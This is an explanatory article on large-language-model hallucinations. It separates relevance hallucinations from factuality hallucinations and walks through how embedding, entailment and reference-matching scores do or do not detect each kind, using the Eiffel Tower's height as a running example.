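# Relevance hallucinations and factuality hallucinations: telling them apart and measuring each

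## Two kinds of error and the names used for them

Systems built on large language models write summaries and translations and answer questions, and their output is usually fluent whether or not it is right. Researchers call the errors hallucinations, a word that covers two kinds of fault. Output can depart from the input, for example when a summary contains something that is not in the document. Output can also make a false statement about the world. The two faults often occur together, but either can occur alone. If a document contains a mistake, a summary that repeats it is false even though it follows the document exactly. A summary that silently corrects the mistake is true but departs from the document.

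The word "hallucination" came to text generation from computer vision, where inventing plausible detail was the aim of work on sharpening and completing images, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022). *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports that in machine translation it then meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation widened it to any part of a summary that the document does not support, even if that part is true. As models grew more capable and people began to ask them questions without supplying a document, the meaning shifted towards factual error. Both the older meaning, content that the input does not support, and the newer one, content that is false about the world, are still in use. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of machine-written summaries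 with marked errors, uses the older meaning, so if a passage says that water smells, the statement that water is odourless counts as a hallucination.

### One question and four answers

Suppose someone gives a model a passage from 2020 that puts the height of the Eiffel Tower at 324 m, and asks how tall the tower is. The passage was correct when it was written, but on 15 March 2022 a helicopter delivered a new radio antenna to the top, raising the tower's height to 330 m, as FOX 2 Detroit reported in *The Eiffel Tower grows even taller, thanks to new antenna* (2022). The passage contains nothing about the life of Gustave Eiffel, whose company designed and built the tower. Here are four answers the model might give.

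| Answer | Topical relevance | Source support | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "324 m" | yes | yes | no (true until 2022) |
| "330 m" | yes | no | yes |
| "350 m" | yes | no | no |
| "Gustave Eiffel was born in Dijon" | no | no | yes |

An output is topically relevant if it is about the same thing as the input. It has source support if the supplied text states or implies its content; many papers call this faithfulness or groundedness. It is true if its content matches the world, regardless of the input or the supplied text.

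A factuality hallucination is output that states something false about the world, whatever the input contains. "324 m" and "350 m" are both factuality hallucinations. A relevance hallucination is output that departs from its input, which includes "330 m", "350 m" and the remark about Dijon. "330 m" answers the question but contradicts the passage, while the remark about Dijon doesn't answer the question. If the passage mentioned Eiffel's birth in Dijon, it would support the remark, but the remark would still be off topic. Because either fault can occur without the other, a single "relevance" score has to combine them or measure only one. The two terms therefore cover three properties that need measuring: whether the output is true, whether the input supports it, and whether it answers the question.

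The example also shows that an answer's text alone isn't enough to tell whether it is an error. Someone who wants a faithful summary of the passage needs "324 m", but a visitor who wants to know the current height needs "330 m". A scorer that compares answers with the passage will rate "324 m" higher, and one that compares them with a current reference work will rate "330 m" higher, however good the method of comparison is. The answer "324 m in 2020" could pass both checks, because the passage supports it and it is still true, but it doesn't give the visitor the current height.

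The language-generation researcher Ehud Reiter argues in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* that a yes-or-no label is a simplification. Errors differ in how much harm they do. In a summary of a medical consultation, wrongly recording that the patient vomited is serious, but the same mistake about the patient's wife probably isn't. Words are also vague. Readers of a basketball report disagreed about whether a sentence on a team's "frontcourt" was wrong, because some took the word to mean two players and others three. "Tall" is vague too. The tower's architectural height, which excludes antennas, is 300 m, so a reader who takes the word in that sense could defend a fifth answer that the table would mark as false. Reiter would also count a literally true statement as a hallucination if it leads readers to believe something untrue. That is reasonable from the reader's side, but it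 makes truth harder to score, because such a statement would pass if checked on its own.

"Relevance hallucination" is an uncommon term. Most papers on missing source support call such output unfaithful or ungrounded, and they have no standard name for going off topic. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus of answers to questions in Arabic, has a similar category, "irrelevant response", for replies that are off topic or do not meaningfully address the question. It groups these with unintelligible output, as replies with no usable factual answer. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, treat irrelevance and incorrectness as separate properties, and build irrelevant examples by pairing a question with the correct answer to a different question. The Dijon remark is an error of this kind. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in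 *Factuality of Large Language Models*, treat relevance as related to but distinct from factuality, and note that a factually correct model can still hallucinate by going off topic or by giving more detail than the user requested.

### The names in the literature

The oldest of the common schemes classifies output only by comparing it with the source. Ji and colleagues call output an intrinsic hallucination when it contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination when the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Their example of an intrinsic error is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article gives 2019. In the tower example, "330 m" and "350 m" are both intrinsic hallucinations, even though one of them is true, and the remark about Dijon is extrinsic. Ji and colleagues note that extrinsic material can be true and even useful as background.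 They treat factuality, meaning agreement with world knowledge, as a separate quality, and credit a 2020 paper by Maynez and colleagues with that distinction.

A scheme with no category for false statements about the world became awkward once models answered questions without any source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. Its factuality category includes both contradictions of known facts and fabrications that nobody can verify. One of its examples is an answer claiming that the construction of the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed, to extinction. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the same two headings.

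In this scheme, faithfulness hallucination has several subtypes, two of which correspond to the two faults in the tower example. Context inconsistency is a conflict with text the user supplied, as when a summary moves the source of the Nile from the Great Lakes region to the mountains of central Africa. Instruction inconsistency is a failure to do what the user asked. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and receives the reply that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true and on topic, but it does not translate the question. Instruction inconsistency is thus broader than going off topic, and a measure of topic alone could miss it.

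Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, distinguish input-conflicting, context-conflicting and fact-conflicting hallucination. They divide the user's input into an instruction and the material to work on, so input-conflicting hallucination again covers both faults. By "context" they mean what the model itself wrote earlier, whereas most writing on question answering uses the word for text supplied with the question, such as a retrieved passage. In their example of context-conflicting hallucination, a reply begins by discussing Adam Silver as commissioner of the NBA and then switches to his predecessor, Stern. They treat everything unverifiable as fact-conflicting to keep the standard workable, but acknowledge that others disagree.

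The clearest terms come from *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024), which covers 105 evaluation methods. It separates source faithfulness, which is consistency with the supplied input, from world factuality, which is agreement with established knowledge. Its example is a news item that misnames a Taylor Swift album as *1988*. A summary that keeps "1988" is faithful but false, while one that corrects it to "1989" is true but unfaithful. This is like the tower example, except that the news item was wrong from the start, whereas the passage about the tower became wrong later.

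| Scheme | Topical relevance | Source support | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | no separate name | intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination | factuality, kept outside the scheme |
| Huang and colleagues | faithfulness hallucination (instruction inconsistency) | faithfulness hallucination (context inconsistency) | factuality hallucination |
| Zhang and colleagues | input-conflicting (conflict with the instruction) | input-conflicting (conflict with the material) | fact-conflicting |
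| Qi and colleagues | no separate name | source faithfulness | world factuality |

Context-conflicting hallucination and logical inconsistency, which Huang and colleagues class as a subtype of faithfulness hallucination, have no column in the table because both are conflicts between parts of the output. An example of logical inconsistency is a worked solution that reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. No scheme in the table has a term that covers only going off topic. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the overlap between such schemes as a sign that the field is still defining its categories. Readers therefore need to know which column a reported "hallucination rate" belongs to before they can interpret it.

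### A rival division, by training data

In *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data. They treat agreement with the world as a separate property, factuality, which needs its own tests, and they reject the practice of counting false statements as hallucinations. They keep the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefine them. Intrinsic hallucination is now output that contradicts the input or lacks support in it, and extrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the training data.

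Bang and colleagues give several reasons for distinguishing hallucination from factuality. A test of factuality needs an authority outside the model, and people may find it hard to agree on one, while a test of hallucination can in principle use only material that the model has seen. The remedies also differ. Abstention, in which a model declines to answer when it is unsure, reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, whereas retrieving fresh documents adds knowledge. The world also changes after training ends. In their example, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 names Tokyo in 2021 when asked about the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is out of date after the Paris games of 2024, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination, because the model repeated what its data contained. They criticise both Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues for leaving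 this distinction out.

Under the proposal, the answer "324 m" for the tower's height is no longer a hallucination, because it agrees with the passage. Without the passage, a model whose training ended in 2020 would give the same answer from memory, and this would be a failure of factuality but not a hallucination. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) instead classifies this case as "outdatedness hallucination". "330 m", given against the passage, is an intrinsic hallucination although it is true. "350 m" also conflicts with the passage. Without the passage, "350 m" is an extrinsic hallucination only if the training data lack support for it, because Bang and colleagues do not count an output as an extrinsic hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. A single web page with the wrong height could therefore make an invented answer a factual error rather than a hallucination.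 The remark about Dijon fits the proposal badly. The training data very likely support it but the input does not, so it would have to count as intrinsic, like answers that contradict the passage.

The proposal has some value for developers, who need to know whether a wrong answer came from stale data or from invention. It is hard for outsiders to apply, though, because they can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models trained on it, and by asking about things that do not exist, for which no training text can supply an answer. For a person who only wants to know the height of the tower, "324 m" is wrong under either name. The broader usage, which counts any false statement about the world as a factuality hallucination whatever its cause, matches what that person would want to measure.

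The word "extrinsic" has at least three meanings. Ji and colleagues use it for output that nobody can check against the source. Huang and colleagues, describing earlier work, use it for output that nobody can check against the source or external knowledge bases. Bang and colleagues use it for output that conflicts with the training data. The remark about Dijon is extrinsic only in the first sense, since any encyclopaedia confirms it.

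Liu and colleagues try to settle such disputes by making the evaluator's choice explicit. In one of their examples, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation would probably call the reply a hallucination, and a researcher on question answering would not. Liu and colleagues therefore require the evaluator to specify a reference world, which fixes the facts for the task, and a conflict policy, which decides what prevails when sources disagree. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. With the passage as the reference world, "330 m" is false and "324 m" is true; with the present-day world, the verdicts swap. The account handles source support and truth well but is less useful for topical relevance,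 because the remark about Dijon is a true claim about the real world and so is not a hallucination under the definition as stated.

### The tools of measurement

To score output automatically, evaluators need a way to compare it with the question, the context, or a reference, which is a text or answer they take as correct. References can become outdated. A test set from 2020 with "324 m" as its reference answer would now count the old height as correct.

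An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that a trained model assigns to a text so that texts used in similar ways lie close together. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction. For embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

that is, the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the two lengths. With only two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) uses the measure to compare generated summaries with a reference text and describes a value of 1 as complete overlap between the embeddings. Overlap of embeddings is not agreement about facts. "The tower is 330 m tall" and "The tower is 350 m tall" differ in a single digit, and an embedding model will normally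 place them very near each other.

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual application, in which the source is the first text, the output is the second, and any result other than implication is a warning of unfaithfulness. With the 2020 passage as the first text, a perfect entailment model would return "implies" for "324 m", "contradicts" for "330 m" and "neutral" for the birthplace. If the first text were instead a news report from March 2022, such as Euronews' *Eiffel Tower grows six metres after new antenna attached* (2022), which gives the new height as 330 m, the model would return "contradicts" for "324 m" and "implies" for "330 m".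 The same model measures source support when given the passage and comes close to measuring truth when given the news report.

Longer outputs mix true and false statements, so many methods first split them into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris, opened in 1889 and is 350 m tall" contains three claims, two of them true, for a score of about 0.67. Wang and colleagues describe automatic fact-checkers that look up evidence for each claim in Wikipedia or on the web and report the share that is true. Liu and colleagues warn that splitting should preserve how certain a statement was, since "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true". Dropping a date can also introduce an error, as when a splitter makes a true claim false by shortening "324 m in 2020" to "324 m".

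A judge model is a language model that grades another model's output, usually according to written instructions. It is the most flexible of these tools and therefore the easiest to misread. A judge that sees only the question and the answer "330 m" can assess whether the answer is on topic, but it has to rely on its own memory to assess whether the answer is true. If it also receives the passage and an instruction to check whether the passage supports the answer, it should reject the same answer.

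Researchers also test detectors on outputs that people have already labelled good or bad. A common summary of the results is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad output as worse than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two bad outputs receive hallucination scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two good ones receive 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four possible pairs of a bad and a good output are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means that the score tends to rank good outputs as worse than bad ones. For example, one statistic that Yeats and colleagues computed from a model's internal states had an AUROC of 0.94 for irrelevant responses and 0.03 for incoherent ones. Reversing the score would make it work for incoherence but fail for irrelevance, so the user would have to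 know in advance which fault to expect.

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks outputs, but using the detector requires choosing a threshold above which it flags them. The false positive rate, which is the share of good outputs wrongly flagged, then matters. If 50 of 1,000 answers are bad, a 10% false positive rate means 95 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the flags are wrong even if the detector catches every bad answer. A detector that treats every departure from the passage as a false statement would also wrongly flag "330 m".

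## How departure from the input is scored

A score for relevance hallucination compares the answer with the question, the supplied text, or both, so it requires no knowledge of the world. Such scores suit retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which look up documents and pass them to a model along with the question. Developers of these systems rarely have a stored correct answer for every question a user might ask.

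### Comparing the answer with the question

The simplest score is cos(q, a), the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the question q and the answer a. One embedding for a long answer hides a passage that wanders off, so Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, work sentence by sentence. In their framework, written with banks in mind, each answer sentence aᵢ gets the highest cosine it reaches with any sentence qⱼ of the question, and the score for an answer of k sentences is the average:

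relevance = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, qⱼ).

If three sentences have best-match scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, which may look acceptable. Sudjianto and colleagues instead take the lowest score, here 0.2, when every part of an answer has to be relevant.

A question and a good answer to it are different kinds of text, however. "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" has no words in common with "324 m" and nearly all of them in common with "The Eiffel Tower is very tall", which is useless as an answer. The evaluation toolkit RAGAS gets round this by turning the answer back into a question. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, give a language model the answer with the instruction "Generate a question for the given answer", collect n questions q₁ to qₙ in this way, and average their similarity to the real one:

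answer relevance = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(q, qᵢ).

*A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) still computes answer relevance by the same steps.

Es and colleagues define answer relevance so that it ignores factuality and penalises incomplete or redundant answers. If a user asks for the Eiffel Tower's height and opening year and the answer gives only the height, the generated questions will be about height alone and will match the real one less well. "The Eiffel Tower is 350 m tall" leads to the question "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?", as does the same sentence with 324 or 330. Because the generated question leaves out the number, a better embedding model would not help. The bare answer "324 m" could score lower than any of these sentences, since a model given only a length may well generate a question about a bridge or a running track.

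### Comparing the answer with the supplied text

When the system has retrieved several documents, most of them may have nothing to do with the answer, and one good match is enough. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, therefore scores departure from a set of documents D as

departure = 1 − max over d in D of cos(a, d).

With cosines of 0.82, 0.40 and 0.35 to three documents, the departure is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. The formula treats the whole answer as one point, so one invented sentence among ten barely changes the score. Sinha also computes a word-level score, the share of the answer's content words whose similarity to every word in the documents is below 0.3. An unfamiliar name would raise this share. A wrong number might not, because the embedding of "350" may well be close to that of "324". Even if it did, the increase would be small because the number is only one of several content words.

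Sudjianto and colleagues again compare sentences. For an answer of k sentences and a context with sentences cⱼ, their score is

groundedness = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, cⱼ),

and they treat the answer sentence with the lowest best match as the likeliest hallucination. Despite the name, the formula measures only resemblance. "The Eiffel Tower is not 324 m tall" resembles the passage very closely and contradicts it.

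Sudjianto and colleagues measure completeness with the same calculation, but exchange the roles of answer and context. They find the best match in the answer for each context sentence, then average the scores. This detects omissions, which matter in a summary. A good answer to a question about one fact should score low, since most of the passage is irrelevant to the question. They also suggest the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of sentence embeddings into another, but in practice they replace it with a different measure, the average distance over all pairs of sentences. If a summary copies a two-sentence document word for word, its Wasserstein distance from the document is 0, while the average over pairs is half the distance between the two sentences.

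### The Semantic Grounding Index

The Semantic Grounding Index (SGI) uses the question and the context together. Marin (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, starts from the idea that an answer which draws on the context should move away from the wording of the question and towards that of the context. The index is a ratio of two angles between embeddings,

SGI = θ(a, q) / θ(a, c), where θ(x, y) = arccos(cos(x, y)).

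If an answer lies 50° from the question and 40° from the context, its index is 50/40 = 1.25. An index above 1 means the answer is closer to the context than to the question, which is usually read as a sign that it drew on the context. If the answer instead lay 30° from the question and 60° from the context, its index would be 30/60 = 0.5. Marin calls that pattern "semantic laziness", meaning that the model stayed near the question and made little use of the context.

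Marin uses angles because, unlike cosines, they obey the triangle inequality: no side of a triangle on the sphere is longer than the other two together. This limits the values the index can take:

|θ(q, c)/θ(a, c) − 1| ≤ SGI ≤ θ(q, c)/θ(a, c) + 1.

Suppose again that the answer is 40° from the context. If the question and the context are 10° apart, the index must be between 0.75 and 1.25. If they are 80° apart, it can be anywhere from 1 to 3. Marin concludes that the index should separate good answers from bad ones better when the question and the context differ more, and found this pattern in test data. However, the bounds depend on the ratio of this gap to the answer's distance from the context, not on the gap alone. With a 10° gap and an answer 5° from the context, the index could again be anywhere from 1 to 3.

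Dividing one angle by the other loses information about how large they are. An answer 100° from the question and 80° from the context also gets 1.25, although it resembles neither. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), a later paper by the same author, therefore excludes off-topic answers from the index's scope. The index also depends on good retrieval. An answer that closely follows a retrieved document about the wrong tower will get a high value.

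Closeness to the question raises cos(q, a) but lowers the SGI, so the two scores can conflict when used together. The answer "The Eiffel Tower is 324 m tall" nearly restates its question, and it may lie closer to the question than to a long paragraph on the tower's dimensions and materials. It would then have an SGI below 1 even though the paragraph supports it. Marin's results fit this concern, since most of the separation between good and bad answers came from the angle to the question, and the index worked best for long answers to short questions.

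Marín proposes the Directional Grounding Index in the 2026 paper for systems without a context. The method takes the arrow from the question's embedding to the answer's and scales it to length 1. Averaging such arrows over question–answer pairs that people have verified gives a typical direction, and the index is the cosine between the new arrow and this direction. A value near 1 means that the answer lies in the typical direction from its question. A direction learned from one kind of data does not always transfer to another, so a variant uses only the verified pairs whose questions are most like the new one.

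### Why similarity follows topic

All the scores so far rest on embeddings, and most current embedding models for sentences learn by contrastive training. A training step takes two texts that belong together, such as a question and a reply to it, along with some texts drawn at random. It then adjusts the model so that the related texts move closer and the random ones move away. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, analyse a widely used form of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a related pair x and y and random texts xᵢ it is

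loss = −log [ e^(cos(x, y)/τ) / ( e^(cos(x, y)/τ) + Σᵢ e^(cos(xᵢ, y)/τ) ) ],

averaged over pairs, where τ is a fixed number that controls how strongly differences in cosine count. Take τ = 0.5, a related pair with a cosine of 0.8, and a single random text with a cosine of 0.3. The loss is about 0.31. If the model moves the random text away until its cosine is 0, the loss falls to about 0.18.

Wang and Isola prove that, as the number of random texts grows, the loss minus a constant that depends only on that number approaches the sum of two terms, which they call alignment and uniformity. The alignment term is smallest when the two members of every related pair have the same embedding, and the uniformity term is smallest when embeddings spread evenly over all directions. Neither term depends on whether a text is true. If the training data includes a web page that wrongly answers a question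 about the tower's height with "350 m", training pulls that answer's embedding towards the question's, just as it would for the right answer.

Marín infers that a right and a wrong answer will lie close together whenever they share the same vocabulary, names and sentence form. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" should lie in the same neighbourhood relative to a question asking for the capital of Australia. Marín presents this as a working hypothesis, which has not yet been formally proved for all contrastive models.

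Training for uniformity favours spreading different texts apart, so a model could learn to keep "324 m" and "350 m" well separated. That separation wouldn't show which is true when the answers are compared with the question, because the question contains no height. It could help when they are compared with the passage, which does contain one. Some developers also include labelled contradictions among the texts that training pushes apart, which should make a model more sensitive to conflicts between an answer and a passage. But such a conflict shows only that the passage doesn't support the answer, and the passage itself may be wrong.

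*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 widely used embedding models distinguish between numbers in synthetic financial text, where growth of 2% and growth of 20% mean very different things. The models generally struggled to capture numerical detail, and a height that is wrong by 26 m is the same kind of detail.

### Why a fixed threshold does not carry over

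To use any of these scores as a detector, someone has to choose the cosine below which the system flags an answer. The meaning of a figure such as 0.8 depends on the embedding model. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) reports that 0.71 indicates a strong match in one small model, BGE-small. Another, E5-small, gives most distinct pairs about 0.85 and needs a threshold of about 0.92 for comparable results. A cut-off of 0.8 would therefore accept most unrelated pairs under E5-small and reject some strong matches under BGE-small. Those figures come from a search for similar functions in C code, but Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, describes the same problem for ordinary sentences, where each model's cosines fall within their own narrow range.

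Researchers noticed the crowding earlier in the representations that language models compute for single words. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that in almost every layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, these representations occupy a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions. In the last layer of GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity of almost 1. If random pairs average 0.99, a pair with a cosine of 0.95 is unusually dissimilar.

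One large number shared by every list can be enough to produce a cone of this kind. The lists (10, 1) and (10, −1), for example, have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) shows that real word representations behave somewhat like this, with a few "rogue" dimensions dominating the cosine between any two words. *IsoScore* (2021) argues against using average cosine as evidence about the shape of an embedding space, because subtracting the mean moves the average cosine towards zero however the points are distributed around the mean. Neither result makes the raw cosine easier to interpret. Contrastive training works against crowding by rewarding uniformity, but the E5-small figures suggest that some crowding can remain.

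In some models the values are arbitrary in a stricter sense. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear models of the kind used to recommend films. Such a model assigns a list of numbers to each user and each film, and predicts a user's interest from the dot product of the two lists, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. Suppose one user has (1, 1) and two films have (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predicted interests are 2 and 0, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying each film's first number by 3 and dividing the user's first number by 3 leaves the predictions unchanged, but the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Rescaling the second numbers instead gives a cosine of −0.8. Under one common training objective, all these versions fit the data equally well, so the films can come out as similar,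 unrelated or opposite.

Steck and colleagues prove this only for linear models, and a second objective they examine has a unique solution. They expect deep models to have similar or larger problems but do not show it. One remedy they suggest is to train on cosine similarity directly, as the contrastive loss above does. Their result is a reason to check how an embedding model was trained before relying on its cosines, but it does not show that the cosines of sentence-embedding models are meaningless.

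Calibration solves part of the problem. Tacheny fits an increasing function that maps each model's cosines onto the scale of human similarity ratings, so one threshold selects pairs of similar quality across six models. But an increasing function never reverses the order of two pairs. If an embedding model places "350 m" closer to the passage than a well-supported answer, "350 m" will still score higher after calibration, and the AUROC will hardly change.

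A threshold can also fail on a new dataset even when the model stays the same. Sinha sorted the scores of known hallucinations and set the threshold low enough to catch about 95% of them. Each score was an average of the two Sinha formulas above and an entailment score. The threshold was 0.474 for answers that Sinha had swapped between questions, and 0.060 for false answers that ChatGPT had written to sound plausible. The plausible false answers averaged 0.332, so a threshold of 0.474 would probably miss most of them. A threshold of 0.060 would flag nearly all the good answers in the same dataset, which averaged 0.302.

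### Testing whether the text supports the answer

Entailment models address source support more directly, because they learn from pairs of texts that people have labelled for implication. Sinha's entailment score splits the answer into sentences, finds for each the document most likely to imply it, and lets the worst sentence decide:

departure = 1 − minᵢ max over d in D of P(d entails aᵢ).

If the best probabilities for three sentences are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1, the departure is 0.9, whereas an average would give 0.35. The formula compares each sentence with one document at a time, which can make it too strict. If one document gives the tower's height as 324 m in 2020 and another reports that a new antenna added 6 m in 2022, the two together imply "330 m", but neither does alone.

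Sudjianto and colleagues pair each answer sentence with the whole context, which avoids that problem but makes the first text much longer. They also turn the classifier's decision into a graded score. The entailment model reads context and sentence together and produces one embedding x for the combination. A linear classifier with weights w and constant b then places x on one side or the other of a boundary, at a signed distance

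D = (w · x + b) / |w|,

and the score is 1/(1 + e^(−D)). A distance of 2 on the entailment side gives 0.88, and the same distance on the other side gives 0.12. The method uses an embedding, as the cosine scores do. The difference is that this embedding represents the two texts jointly, and that its training labels concerned what follows from what.

Some companies train models for this purpose. The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), from the software company Vectara, takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns a number between 0 and 1. According to *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025), a score of 0.8 from version 2.1 means an 80% probability that the answer is consistent with the context. In Sardana's example, the answer "I am in California" scores 0.3 against the context "I am in the United States". The answer could well be true, but the context doesn't establish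 it. Sardana got better results by including the question in the premise along with the context. That makes sense for short answers, since "324 m" is hardly a statement without the question.

Lynx, from Patronus AI, is a language model further trained to return a verdict of pass or fail. Its instructions forbid output that adds information to the document or contradicts it, so even a true addition should fail. Both HHEM and Lynx were trained on the errors of particular language models, and Sardana warns that it is unclear how well they will perform on future models, which will make different errors.

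RAGAS has its own measure of source support, which it calls faithfulness. A language model first splits the answer into atomic claims, then decides for each claim whether the context supports it. If S is the set of claims and V the set of supported ones, the score is

faithfulness = |V| / |S|.

Suppose the passage places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and gives its height as 324 m. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris and is 330 m tall" contains two claims, and the passage supports only the first, so the sentence's faithfulness is 0.5. Checking the same claims against a current encyclopaedia instead would give a score of 1.

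The share of supported claims also depends on how many claims an answer makes. An answer with one unsupported claim scores 0.5 if it makes two claims and 0.9 if it makes ten, so the same error lowers a long answer's score less than a short one's. The formula is undefined for an answer with no claims, such as a reply that says only that the model cannot help. Developers have to decide separately whether to count such an abstention as faithful.

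### The four answers under both kinds of score

The table applies these scores to the four answers about the tower, each written as a full sentence and compared with the 2020 passage that gives 324 m. The entries are expected values, not measurements, and assume that the models behind the formulas work as intended.

| Answer | RAGAS answer relevance | Best cosine match in the passage | Entailment by the passage | RAGAS faithfulness |
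|---|---|---|---|---|
| "324 m" | high | high | implied | 1 |
| "330 m" | high | high | contradicted | 0 |
| "350 m" | high | high | contradicted | 0 |
| "Gustave Eiffel was born in Dijon" | lower | lower | neutral | 0 |

The two kinds of score differ most on "350 m". This answer addresses the right property of the right tower and matches the passage's wording except for one number. Its RAGAS answer relevance should be as high as that of "324 m", and its cosine similarity with the passage should be nearly as high. The SGI would also barely change, because both of its angles stay almost the same. A developer who monitored only these scores would miss the invented height. An entailment model or a claim-by-claim check should reject the answer, since the passage gives a different figure.

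Cosine similarity and entailment give these opposite results from the same passage, so what a score measures depends heavily on the method as well as on the comparison text. The comparison text limits what the score can detect. Within that limit, cosine similarity mostly measures what a text is about, while entailment measures what it asserts.

The remark about Dijon can produce the reverse disagreement. As the passage stands, both kinds of score should be lower for the remark, although its cosines may not be very low, because "Eiffel" appears in the question, the passage and the answer. If the passage mentioned Eiffel's birthplace, the remark would have a faithfulness of 1 and pass an entailment test. RAGAS answer relevance should be lower in either case, because a question generated from the remark would be "Where was Gustave Eiffel born?"

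A three-way entailment model also distinguishes the contradiction in "350 m" from the remark about Dijon, which is merely unsupported. HHEM and RAGAS faithfulness give both a low score. None of these scores can separate "330 m" from "350 m", since the passage contradicts both.

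## How false statements are scored

Methods for scoring factuality hallucination compare a model's answer with a proxy for the facts, because they cannot check it against the world directly. The proxy is usually a stored reference answer for short answers and a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, for long ones. Where neither exists, some methods compare several answers that the model gives to the same question.

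### Matching a reference answer

Exact match, the strictest score for short answers, is 1 if the answer and the reference are identical and 0 otherwise. Scorers usually clean both texts first as *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes, by lowercasing them and removing punctuation and articles. If the reference for the Eiffel Tower's current height is "330 m", the answer "330 m" scores 1 and "350 m" scores 0, but the correct answer "330 metres" also scores 0.

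Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). "350 m" shares one of its two words with "330 m", so it scores 0.5. An abstention gets 0 on both scores in the same paper, so an invented height scores higher than "I don't know" under word-overlap F1.

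ROUGE, a family of scores common in summarization research, also counts shared wording. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and computes precision and recall from its length. The table compares three answers with the reference "The Eiffel Tower is 330 m tall".

| Answer | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is 330 m tall" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
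| "The Eiffel Tower is 350 m tall" | 0 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| "It is 330 metres high" | 0 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The false answer scores more than twice as high as the true paraphrase. Besta, Paleari and colleagues (2024), in *CHECKEMBED*, make the same criticism of ROUGE, which depends on surface wording and gives valid paraphrases low scores. When researchers use ROUGE to decide which outputs are wrong, their tests of detectors have the same fault.

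BERTScore replaces identical words with similar ones. A language model gives each word an embedding that depends on the sentence around it. For an answer with m words xᵢ and a reference with words yⱼ, precision is

P = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ),

recall exchanges the two texts, and the score is again the harmonic mean. This helps the paraphrase, because "metres" and "m" should have similar embeddings. It also helps the false answer. If "350" and "330" have a cosine of 0.9 and the other six words match perfectly, the false sentence scores (6 + 0.9)/7 = 0.99. The truth of the sentence depends on one word, which makes up only a seventh of the average.

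### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

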